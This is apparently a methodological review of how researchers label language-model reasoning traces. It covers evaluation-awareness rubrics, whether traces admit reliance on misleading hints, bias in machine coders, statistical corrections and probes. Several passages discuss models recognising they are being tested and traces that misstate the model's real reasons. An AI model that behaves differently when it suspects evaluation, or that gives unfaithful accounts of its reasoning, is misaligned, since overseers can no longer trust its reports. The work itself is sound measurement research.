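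For the versions of the Olmo3 model that had been through the later stages of training, the loose rubric scored 57% to 67% of responses as positive, compared with about 3% to 6% for the strict one. For two Qwen3 models, the rubrics agreed on most responses because each gave a zero to about 95% or more, but they seldom gave positive scores to the same responses. For Qwen3-8B, the published figures imply that roughly 160 of 3,000 responses were positive under the strict rubric, 90 under the loose one and only about 12 under both. Kappa was 0.06 for that model and no higher than 0.09 for any model.

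The team then read 80 responses that had scored 0 on the strict rubric and at least 75 on the loose one, taking 20 from each of four models. Only four explicitly mentioned a test. Most of the others were about the assigned role or the instructions. In one response, which scored 95 out of 100 on the loose rubric, the model was playing a supermarket manager with orders to blame a closure on the safety of the area, and it reasoned about how to avoid mentioning money.

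Heidari and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the disagreements for the two Olmo3 Think models involve only talk of persona or caution. They conclude that the strict rubric doesn't make the rate of awareness look artificially low. They are surely right that the loose rubric is worse, but the remaining 5% still amounts to many responses. For the bigger Olmo3 Think model, about 1,630 responses were positive only under the loose rubric. If 5% of those mention a test, the strict rubric missed around 80 cases, compared with the 183 it flagged. With a sample of 80, the true share could be as high as 12%, which would mean about 200 missed cases.

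The rubrics differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the wording caused the difference. One prompt even describes the text as the model's internal thinking, while the other describes it as the model's final answer. The team also didn't check the judge against human raters, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

Some of the sentences would be hard for human coders to label too. In another response, a model was playing a spokesman for an American football team, and a reporter had asked whether he was sure. The model wrote, "They're probably skeptical or testing my confidence." "They" may refer to the reporter in the story or to the user testing the model. The response scored 1 under the strict rubric, for weak or ambiguous evidence, and 98 under the loose one. Zhuang and Aranguri list an almost identical sentence, "Maybe the user is testing my confidence", among their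 examples of evaluation awareness.

### What fifteen correct negatives can show

Donnelly and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to give each trace two yes/no labels. Test-question awareness means the model that wrote the trace infers that the question is test-like or part of an evaluation. Evaluation-intent awareness means it infers that the user intends to evaluate it. GPT-5.6 Terra was given the model's reasoning but not the question that prompted it.

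One author checked 50 traces from Qwen3.5-27B, 35 of which the judge had given one or both labels. Counting either label as evaluation awareness, the author agreed with the judge on 47 traces, or 94%. The team reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.89, and kappa works out at 0.86, so the choice of measure makes little difference here. In all three disagreements, the judge had flagged the trace and the author had not. The team doesn't say whether the author could see the judge's labels, and seeing them might have encouraged agreement.

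The check gives a fair idea of how often a flag is correct, since the author confirmed 32 of 35. It says much less about what the judge misses. The author found no mistakes among the 15 negatives, but 15 is a small number. If the judge were wrong about a share m of all its negatives, the chance of drawing 15 correct ones at random would be (1 − m)¹⁵. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 0.18. At 95% confidence, the check therefore rules out a miss rate above roughly 18% among the negatives, but nothing lower. (A two-sided interval would reach 22%.)

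If the judge is wrong about 18% of the traces it doesn't flag, it can miss most of the real cases when it flags few traces. For example, if it flags 100 of 1,000 traces and is right about 91 of them, it misses 162 cases among the other 900. The true rate of evaluation awareness would then be about 25%, compared with the 10% the judge reported. If it flagged 450 traces with the same error rates, it would miss only about 99 cases and correctly flag about 410.

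Nothing suggests that the judge is anywhere near this bad, and 15 correct negatives out of 15 is the best result the sample allowed. But an estimate of how common evaluation awareness is depends on the negatives at least as much as on the positives. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 26% from the ten traces in which Zhuang and Aranguri's judge found nothing. To bring the limit down to 1%, a person would have to read about 300 randomly chosen negatives without finding a mistake.

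Negative labels also take longer to check than positive ones. Both judges have to quote the words that justify a positive label, so a reader can confirm it in seconds. A negative label comes with no quotation, so checking it means reading the whole trace.

### Do narrower definitions help?

Splitting evaluation awareness into narrower labels can reveal different patterns that a single label would average together. Donnelly and colleagues found that the base model mentioned a test-like question in 34.5% of its traces on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and never mentioned the user's intent. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it mentioned a test-like question in 0.5% of traces and the user's intent in 14.0%. The team also trained a copy of the model to add a § sign to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the base model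 had mentioned a test-like question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often where it had mentioned the user's intent (−0.09).

Zhuang and Aranguri divided the concept differently and also found a difference. Qwen3-32B complied with 57% of the harmful requests when it wrote that the user was testing its capabilities, compared with 25% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. They inserted such statements into other traces to see whether the framing causes the difference, but they report the direction of the effect inconsistently, so the correlation is better supported than a causal claim.

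The drawback is that coders have new boundaries to disagree about. The sentences in the table are invented, and their labels seem to follow from each team's definitions.

| Sentence in a trace | Strict rubric, 0 to 3 | Test question or intent | Capabilities or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This looks like an exam question." | Probably 1 | Test question | Perhaps none, since it doesn't say that the user is testing the model |
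| "They may be testing whether I can keep to the word limit." | 1 | Intent | Capabilities |
| "They may be testing whether I'll lie." | 1 | Intent | Safety |
| "They may be testing how I handle this." | 1 | Intent | Safety if the surrounding text is about harm, otherwise perhaps neither |
| "They've dressed this up as a film scene to get round my rules." | 0 | Probably none | None |

In the check by Donnelly and colleagues, the author and the judge agreed on all 50 traces about test-question awareness and on 46 about intent. The difference is small but in the expected direction. After the split, a coder can read test-question awareness almost directly from the text, because traces often include an explicit statement that a question looks like a benchmark item, while the intent label still requires inferring someone's purpose.

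The easier label is also further from what worries safety researchers. A model that writes "this looks like an exam question" may have recognised the kind of question without suspecting that anyone is testing it, since a real user such as a student could paste one in. The judge gave the test-question label to 7.5% of the base model's traces on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Some of those users may have been trying out the chatbot, and others may have been doing their homework.

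The line between capabilities and safety often depends on a single word. Under Zhuang and Aranguri's grading rules, a trace describes a capabilities test if the model writes that the user is testing whether it *can* get round a restriction, and a safety test if it writes that the user is testing whether it *will*. People use "see if I can" and "see if I'll" almost interchangeably, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. The judge was also inconsistent about some phrases. Of 371 traces into which the team had inserted the phrase "generate harmful content", it labelled 40% safety, 27% capabilities, 27% neither and 6% both.

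Agreement was lower for this finer distinction. On 54 traces, kappa between the judge and one person was about 0.73 for the four-way choice, after the team had excluded five traces that the person considered false alarms. The disagreement was mostly over the label "both", which the person gave to eight traces and the judge gave to only three of those. When the team treated capabilities and safety as separate yes/no labels, kappa rose to 0.80 and 0.81. That is a good reason to record them separately, although the coder still has to decide what the model meant by "handle".

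## How labelling choices change the findings

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave the same 10,276 reasoning traces to three automatic coders and got three different results. The traces came from 12 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. Young had added a hint to each question that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and kept only the cases in which the model switched to that answer. The coders then decided whether each trace acknowledged the hint:

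- A keyword search, with 38 patterns for phrases such as "professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces.
- A two-stage method, which ran the same search and then had three language models vote on the traces without a match, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, found one in 69.7%.

The choice of coder also changed the order of the models. The table gives four of the 12.

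| Model | Two-stage method | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Yet Young writes in *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study of the same traces, that "relative rankings remain stable across both classifiers". This is true of the bottom two places, but not of a model that drops from first to seventh.

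### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

The coders disagreed most about the professor's opinion, which Young calls a sycophancy hint.

| | Sonnet: acknowledged | Sonnet: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 |
| Two-stage method: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 |

The two-stage method and Sonnet agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 traces, or 56.5%. The two-stage method labelled 97.2% of traces "yes" and Sonnet labelled 53.9% "yes", so the agreement expected by chance is 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

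Kappa was only 0.06 because Sonnet applied a much stricter standard than the two-stage method, not because either coder was guessing. The table shows that Sonnet rejected 54 of the 56 traces that the two-stage method rejected. Given how often each coder accepted a trace, kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.064.

Young illustrates the difference with a trace that mentions the professor's suggestion of B, describes a careful analysis and ends with "I also arrive at B." The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the hint. Sonnet was prompted to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the answer depended on it, and classified it as not load-bearing because of the analysis.

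The two-stage method mixes these definitions. Young explains in the companion study that the three voting models got the same "load-bearing" question as Sonnet but saw only traces without a keyword. Those traces had to show reliance, while a mention was enough for traces that contained a keyword.

The better standard depends on the purpose. Recording whether a trace mentions the hint is enough to find out whether outside advice was present, but finding out whether the trace gives the model's real reasons requires the stricter label. If a model switched to B after reading the hint, a claim in its trace that it reached B independently may be false. Young had no human labels, so the study can't show how accurately any coder applied its own standard.

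Young's keyword rates by model, weighted by the number of traces, average 74.4%, but the rates by hint type average about 82%. If the second average is right, the language models' vote added less than one percentage point instead of eight. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the two-stage method and Sonnet, but their similar totals can hide disagreement. For hints about an automatic grader, their rates were 80.6% and 77.7%, yet their labels differed on 543 of 2,829 traces, because most of the differences cancelled out in the totals.

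Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical study asked a narrower question: whether any sentence mentions the misleading hint. If the hint simply asserts an answer, their instructions count "We are told the correct answer is A" as a mention, but not a sentence that merely reaches answer A. Their kappa of 0.94 compares the machine coder, GPT-4.1, with a person who applied the same definition, whereas Young's 0.06 compares two machine coders with different definitions. The gap suggests that coders can label mentions reliably when they don't also have to judge reliance, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was the better coder.

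The narrower label also has a drawback, because it doesn't show whether a trace says where its information came from. Some of the hints were invented medical facts, and a trace that repeats one as the model's own knowledge counts as disclosing the hint. GPT-4.1 recorded whether each trace attributed the fact to the question, but Linzmayer and Elhadad merged the traces that did with those that didn't, and checked only the merged label. They found that 81% to 98% of traces disclose the hint, but the share that say where the information came from could be lower.

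The 100-item check also shows how a few errors can affect a comparison. GPT-4.1 and the person disagreed on three items, all with invented facts as hints. Each time, GPT-4.1 labelled the hint as mentioned and the person did not. The share of items that never mentioned the hint was 25% for invented facts and 53% for bare assertions under the person's labels, and 20% and 53% under GPT-4.1's. Using GPT-4.1's labels therefore widened the gap from 28 points to 33. That hardly matters here, but similar errors could account for all of a five-point gap in another study.

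### The arithmetic of a rare label

Two numbers describe a coder's errors on a yes/no category. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the coder flags, and specificity is the share of other units that it correctly leaves alone. Together with prevalence, they determine the rate that a study will observe:

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a coder has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and 2% of a model's sentences are truly backtracking. The table shows the results for 10,000 sentences, first with these numbers and then with one number changed at a time.

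| Case | True rate | Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2% | 0.97 | 180 | 294 | 4.7% |
| Same model, backtracking doubled | 4% | 0.97 | 360 | 288 | 6.5% |
| Second model | 2% | 0.94 | 180 | 588 | 7.7% |

In the first row, the observed rate is more than twice the true rate, and 62% of the flagged sentences are false alarms. When the true rate doubles, the observed rate rises by only 37%. The second model backtracks exactly as often as the first, but the coder misreads its style slightly more often and reports 1.6 times as much backtracking. A researcher who saw only the last column would think the two models differed by more than the change produced by the doubling.

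The same errors have little effect on the reported share of a common category. If 40% of sentences were truly calculation, the coder would report 37.8% with a specificity of 0.97 and 39.6% with 0.94.

Labelling errors that are equally frequent in the two groups being compared shrink the difference between them but can't create or reverse one, provided that the coder flags real cases more often than other units. Unequal errors can create or reverse a difference. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove this for a broad class of comparisons and give an example from 1.25 million comments on news articles. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies when crowd workers labelled the comments, but rose by 0.93 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 did.

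Much of the false rise came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more, and people address each other more often deep in a thread. When the researchers changed "you" to "they" in a sample of the comments, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared. A team that suspects "wait" or "hmm" is affecting a machine coder's labels could try the same test on reasoning traces, by removing the word where it adds nothing and labelling the text again.

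Agreement scores did not reveal this bias. When both models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. But toxicity still rose with depth under Haiku's labels, while it fell under both Gemma's and the crowd's. Yue and Vance calculate that even a coder with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level of depth to a rise of 1.65.

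### Longer traces contain more of everything

Differences in trace length can cause unequal errors even when the style is the same. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a 0.5% chance of expressing doubt, independently of the others. A trace of 100 sentences then has a 39% chance of containing at least one expression of doubt, and a trace of 400 sentences has an 87% chance. A study that records only whether a trace contains doubt would conclude that the longer traces are more doubtful.

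False alarms accumulate in the same way. A coder that wrongly flags one sentence in 1,000 will wrongly flag about 10% of the short traces and 33% of the long ones. Its specificity for whole traces is then 0.90 for the model with short traces and 0.67 for the model with long ones, even though it labels individual sentences equally accurately for both.

Limiting how much of a trace the coder reads can have the opposite effect. Young's three voting models received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, or very roughly 1,000 tokens. The median trace was 827 tokens long for MiniMax-M2.5 and 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B, so the voting models could read most of a typical MiniMax trace but only about a quarter of a typical OLMo trace.

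Researchers correct for trace length in different ways. In their study of 28 cognitive elements, Li and colleagues adjusted each trace's scores for length before comparing people with models. Chen and colleagues, whose scheme has 17 categories, used the share of a trace's steps in each category. Some correction was clearly necessary, because MiniMax-M2's traces averaged 431 steps and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 139.

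But a share also depends on the rest of the trace. If a trace has one planning step among 50 and the model then adds 50 steps of arithmetic, the planning share halves, although the model has planned just as much. Dividing by length can also hide a real difference in backtracking, because backtracking itself makes traces longer.

Chen and colleagues also placed each step on a scale from 0 at the start of its trace to 1 at the end. DeepSeek-R1's guesses, which they call Hypothesis Generation, averaged 0.35 in correct traces and 0.47 in incorrect ones. They associate failure with late, unsupported guesses. But guesses could also appear earlier in correct traces because those traces end with more checking. A guess at step 40 of a 100-step trace is at 0.40, and if the model spent another 20 steps confirming its answer, the same guess would be at 0.33.

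Problem difficulty complicates the comparison further, because hard problems tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers. In Chen and colleagues' machine-labelled mathematics data, 77% of the incorrect traces came from AIME, a hard competition, compared with 46% of the correct ones. The rest came from MATH, an easier problem set. AIME traces averaged 191 steps and MATH traces 90. If the team pooled the two sources, as it appears to have done, the comparison of correct with incorrect traces is partly a comparison of MATH with AIME.

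The team checked how the categories vary with length and difficulty. Information Organisation became more common as both increased, which should have made it more common in incorrect traces. It was actually more common in correct traces, so difficulty is unlikely to explain that result. Difficulty could fully explain why Hypothesis Generation, which also increased with both, was more common in incorrect traces. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem would be a better test.

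### When another coder gives another conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of labelling model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. Their term "LLM hacking" is based on "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. LLM hacking can also happen by accident, since every researcher has to choose a model and a prompt.

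In one study, researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of machine labels.

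The table gives the results for GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall risk, and for the small model Llama-3.2-1B.

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they don't. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by 41% on average.

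Researchers could easily manipulate a finding by choosing which model and prompt to use for labelling. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. The figure was still 70% when the choice was limited to the seven best models, any of which a reviewer would probably accept.

The 31% error rate is partly due to the study's strict definition. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the machine labels give 0.06, that counts as an error, although two samples of human labels could easily differ by as much. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the rate approached 70%, but they also occurred far from it, so borderline cases can't explain them all.

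Baumann and colleagues found no relationship between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion, but one would have been hard to detect. They had removed the texts on which people disagreed, so agreement was perfect for most of the tasks for which they report it. Their results for the alternative annotator test, described in the section on machine coders, are more informative because they show that a model that passed the test could still produce wrong conclusions.

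All 18 models are old by now, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But that alone may not remove the problem, since Haiku 5.5, a 2026 model, still reversed the trend in the news comments. Trace studies have the same weakness: the two leading candidates for ThinkARM's coder found very different amounts of checking.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models, prompts and tests before seeing the results, and report every combination they try. For a trace study, relabelling a few thousand steps with a second model and two other prompts would be inexpensive, and readers should be told if the finding changes. Even a finding that stays the same may reflect a bias the models share, so this check can't replace human labels.

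### Correcting the count with human labels

The oldest correction reverses the arithmetic above. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model in the earlier table, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87, or 2%, which is the true rate. In practice, nobody knows the specificity exactly. If a team checks 300 sentences that aren't backtracking and finds nine false alarms, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.6%.

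The formula can also increase the error if a researcher applies one pair of error rates to groups in which the coder behaves differently. Haiku flagged about 65% of the toxic news comments and 19% of the others, so the correction divides the 0.93-point rise in Haiku's labels by the difference between those rates, roughly 0.46. There was no real rise, so the correction more than doubles the error, to 2.02 points.

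Newer methods avoid this by having people label a random sample of the texts that the machine has labelled. The example below uses the same coder on 100,000 sentences, 2% of which are truly backtracking:

1. The machine labels all 100,000 sentences and flags 4.74% of them.
2. People label 2,000 randomly chosen sentences without seeing the machine's labels. They find 40 cases, or 2.00%.
3. In the same 2,000 sentences, the machine flagged 95, or 4.75%. It found 36 of the 40 cases and raised 59 false alarms.
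4. The machine was therefore 2.75 points too high on the sample. Subtracting this from 4.74% gives an estimate of 1.99%.

The estimate is right, and it would be right on average however biased the machine was. But its margin of error is about ±0.8 percentage points, while the 2,000 human labels alone would have given 2.00% ± 0.6 points. Adding 100,000 machine labels made the estimate less precise because the machine made more mistakes in the sample (63) than there were real cases.

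The remedy is to give the machine labels less weight. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, chooses the weight from the data. Here the best weight is about 0.38, which reduces the margin of error to ±0.5. Design-based supervised learning gets a similar result by first estimating the probability that a flagged sentence truly belongs to the category, which here is also about 38%. The machine labels then add as much information as about 900 extra human labels. For a category that covers 40% of sentences, the same machine coder would make 2,000 human labels as informative as roughly 8,000.

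Design-based supervised learning also lets people concentrate on labelling the sentences that matter most, as long as every sentence has a known chance above zero of being selected. If people labelled 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged sentences, the margin would be about ±0.3, though this is rough because the unflagged sentences would contain only about two missed cases. All these margins also treat sentences as independent, so a real study should sample whole traces and allow for wider intervals. A comparison between two models needs a human-labelled sample from each.

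Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels. Mixing them with machine labels without a correction still produced false differences for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Using 100 human labels alone reduced this to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, also produced few false differences, but their rate of missing real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected mixing. With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, the overall risk of error was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used machine labels.

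That result suggests the corrections have limited benefits, but machine labels can still be useful. The tests covered many tasks that the machines coded poorly, and the example above shows how much the benefit depends on accuracy and prevalence. Yue and Vance also found in simulated audits that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so, in the worst cases, only 55% of the time for PPI++ and 79% for design-based supervised learning. Both methods used uniform samples of comments, and small samples often missed the few comments that most influenced the result.

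*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages for several of these methods, so researchers don't have to program them themselves. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method for teams that don't know in advance how many human labels they need. It lets them check the interval as labels arrive and stop when it is narrow enough. Stopping this way would make an ordinary interval unreliable.

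### Comparing effects instead of correcting them

Chen and colleagues used a simpler check, described in the section on machine coders. They tested whether the machine's estimates fell within the intervals from human labels. The table gives their figures in percentage points, and positive numbers mean that a category is more common in correct traces.

| Category | Interval from human labels | Machine estimate |
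|---|---|---|
| Information Organisation | −6.7 to +9.4 | +1.1 |
| Hypothesis Generation | −4.8 to +1.8 | −4.1 |
| Analogy Recall | −6.1 to +0.8 | −3.0 |
| Self-Monitoring Evaluation | −7.3 to +9.2 | −1.8 |

Failing the check would have been a useful warning, but smaller samples make it easier to pass because they widen the intervals. The human-labelled data consist of 30 traces, 15 correct and 15 incorrect. If the interval for Self-Monitoring Evaluation is symmetrical, the human estimate is its midpoint, about +1 point, which still counts as consistent with a negative machine estimate.

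The two columns also describe different traces. People labelled answers to 30 recent competition problems, while the machine estimates come from MATH and older AIME problems. A biased machine coder could still match the human result if the true difference on the problems it labelled happened to offset its bias. Because the human coders started from the machine's suggestions, both columns may contain some of the same errors.

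The size of the main effect is also uncertain. The difference for Information Organisation is 1.1 points in the table but more than 4 points elsewhere in the paper, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Using human labels alone, they would need roughly 1,600 traces instead of 30 to distinguish a 1.1-point difference from zero. It would take less human labelling to have people label a random sample of the machine-labelled traces from scratch and then apply one of the corrections above.

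## Whether the labels describe what the model is doing

Suppose a trace ends, "Let me double-check. 27 + 29 is 56, so the answer is 29." Two coders with the same codebook will both label the sum Verify, and they may agree on every similar sentence in a study. But the model may have written those words only because the traces it learned from usually end that way, and it might have kept its answer whatever the sum came to. The coders' agreement can't rule this out, because they saw only the text.

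### What carries over from think-aloud studies

Psychologists had a similar problem with people who thought aloud. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that such speech is reliable when it expresses what is already in the speaker's short-term memory, and unreliable when the speaker has to infer a process they never attended to. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud can report carrying a 2, but not how they knew that 4 times 6 is 24.

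Critics worried that thinking aloud might change how people think, which psychologists call reactivity, and that people's reports of their thinking might be false. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested for both problems on four different tasks. Thinking aloud changed people's accuracy on two of them, simple addition and a choice between two gambles, and generally slowed people down. Reports that people gave afterwards contained substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four tasks.

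The result for addition counts against Ericsson and Simon's claim, as described in the meta-analysis *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, that people can think aloud without any change in accuracy. Putting something into words can also impair performance when words capture it poorly. *Thoughts Beyond Words* recounts an experiment in which people who had described a face were substantially worse at recognising it.

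Reactivity means something different for a language model because the trace is part of the process. The model computes each new word from the text so far. A person can think without speaking, so speech can disturb the thinking. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) replies to Smagorinsky, a critic who held that thinking reaches "a new level of articulation" when people put it into speech. Reasoning models are built for a similar reason, whether or not that view is right about people.

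The worry about false reports also applies to models. A trace can help a model reach the right answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Ericsson and Simon's reassurance is harder to apply, because it rests on a theory of human short-term memory, and a model may have no comparable store to report from. The incentives also differ. An experimenter asks people to voice their thoughts, whereas training mainly rewards reasoning models for correct answers, as Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Theater*.

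Researchers who study models have a great advantage over Russo and colleagues because they can read a model's internal numbers while it writes and restart it from any sentence as often as they like.

### Finding the labels inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's internal numbers. If the labels matched nothing inside the model, a probe would do no better than guessing.

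Bogdan and colleagues trained a classifier on the last layer of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using the layer's activations averaged over each sentence. It predicted their eight categories with an average F1 of 0.71 and recognised 79% of the sentences labelled uncertainty management. However, the last layer is an awkward choice because the model uses these activations to produce its next word, so they are likely to be closely tied to the wording.

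Jeong and colleagues studied passages of reasoning traces that GPT-5 had labelled with eight operations. They trained probes on some passages and tested them on others. They examined every layer of three models and found the clearest separation between operations in the middle layers, whose results are in the table. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a random passage with the label above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

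| Operation | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (picking out given facts) | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.969 |
| Direct mapping (turning words into notation) | 0.947 | 0.854 | 0.898 |
| Decomposition | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.908 |
| Recall | 0.965 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Deduction | 0.927 | 0.924 | 0.896 |
| Algebraic manipulation | 0.965 | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| Arithmetic computation | 0.956 | 0.939 | 0.954 |
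| Final answer | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.993 |

These are high scores, and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did reliably worse. But none of the eight operations is checking or backtracking.

### Could the probe be reading the words?

A probe might succeed by picking up clues such as the digits in a passage of arithmetic or the "Therefore" that often begins a final answer. So Jeong and colleagues trained other classifiers on the words of each passage alone, and on its position in the trace alone.

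| What the classifier received | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.708 | 0.751 |
| Words of the passage | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.802 |
| Internal numbers | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.899 |

The bottom row is lower than the averages in the previous table, perhaps because it covers more layers. The probe did better than the words alone each time, but the words alone gave 76% to 90% of the probe's advantage over guessing.

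The team then made wording a less useful clue to the label by comparing each passage with one that had similar words but a different label, and with one that had different words but the same label. The probe typically gave closer scores to the passages that shared a label. This held for all eight operations, but the evidence was clear for only five and weak for recall and the two kinds of calculation. The probes for the two Qwen models still scored 0.919 and 0.884 on passages containing words typical of another operation. Even common words such as "so" and "the" had different internal representations depending on the operation around them.

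So the probes detect more than a few telltale words, but they may still detect nothing beyond the text, because word counts miss much of a text's meaning. GPT-5 assigned all the labels by reading the traces, so the text contains enough information to recover them. Any model that represents the meaning of its own text well will also represent that information, whether or not it is performing the labeled operation. A stronger test would feed the finished traces to a second model that didn't write them and train a probe on that model. If the second probe did just as well, both would probably be measuring comprehension of the text rather than the operation itself.

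The team also applied probes trained on correct traces to passages with factual errors, such as wrong sums. The average score was 0.955, compared with 0.971 for error-free passages from the same traces, so the probes detect arithmetic almost as well when it is wrong. That is reasonable for a label that means "attempts a calculation", but a probe for checking might likewise respond equally to checks that work and checks that don't.

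### Replacing a sentence

Interventions give better evidence about what a sentence does. Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's effect on the answer as follows:

1. They restarted the model just before the sentence 100 times and let it continue to an answer.
2. They did the same from just after the sentence, so that every run kept it.
3. From the runs without the original sentence, they kept only those whose replacement differed from it in meaning. Otherwise a sentence that the model almost always writes would look unimportant.
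4. They compared the two sets of final answers, using a measure called KL divergence that is zero when the sets have the same mix.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one in 30% of runs without the sentence and 80% with it. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.58. If the sentence raised that rate only to 32%, the divergence would be about 0.001.

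The team applied this method to 20 traces from ten mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Plan generation and uncertainty management had the largest effects, both in this model and in a second DeepSeek model based on Llama. But under a cruder method, which stops the model at each sentence and forces it to answer, active computation had the largest effect.

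The problem of finding how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has shows why the methods differ. The model was on course to answer 20, which is wrong, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first. That sentence sharply raised the chance of reaching the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence didn't reveal the effect, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

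This is good evidence for the "plan generation" label. A coder who sees only the text can pick out sentences that, on average, affect the answer more than others do, as we would expect of real plans. But the evidence comes from very few problems, and the team calls the work preliminary.

Self-checking sentences had smaller effects. A small effect could mean that a check was meaningless, but a sound check that confirms a correct result should also leave the answer unchanged. To distinguish the two, a researcher could insert an error into the trace and see whether the model's next check finds it.

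Venhoff and colleagues intervened on the model's internal state instead of the text. They built steering vectors from labelled passages and tested them on 50 new tasks. Adding the vector for backtracking or uncertainty made that behaviour more common in the trace, and subtracting it made it less common. The labels therefore correspond to something inside the model that helps produce the labelled text. But the team measured success by the share of text showing the behaviour, so a vector that only made the model write "wait" more often could count as a success if the coder labelled "wait" as backtracking.

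### Checks that find nothing

Wrong answers are a fairer test of checking because they contain errors to find. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often continue with more verification after stating an answer. Chen and colleagues, whose scheme has 17 categories, compared the answers before and after this verification. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five changes were to the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

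In most cases the verification largely repeated the earlier reasoning. The model may have gone through the problem again with the same misunderstanding, as students often do. If so, it did check its work, though badly, and "verify" is a fair label. But the label is misleading if the model wrote something in the form of a check that could not have changed its answer, as it may have done. The text may look the same in both cases.

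Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer and prompted the model, with instructions and examples, to find the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. With this prompting, the two models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, which makes their unprompted double-checks look even weaker.

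But the experiment has no comparison group. The model might have corrected some of the 43 by simply trying again from the same point. An instruction to explain a failure may also reveal that the answer is wrong, information the model lacks when checking its own work. The weakness may not apply to newer models, since Chen and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2 monitored itself more effectively.

Checks in the middle of a trace seem to have more effect than checks of a final answer. In ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 mid-trace checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a final answer. Where a later step explicitly corrected an earlier one, a machine judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% against 5%).

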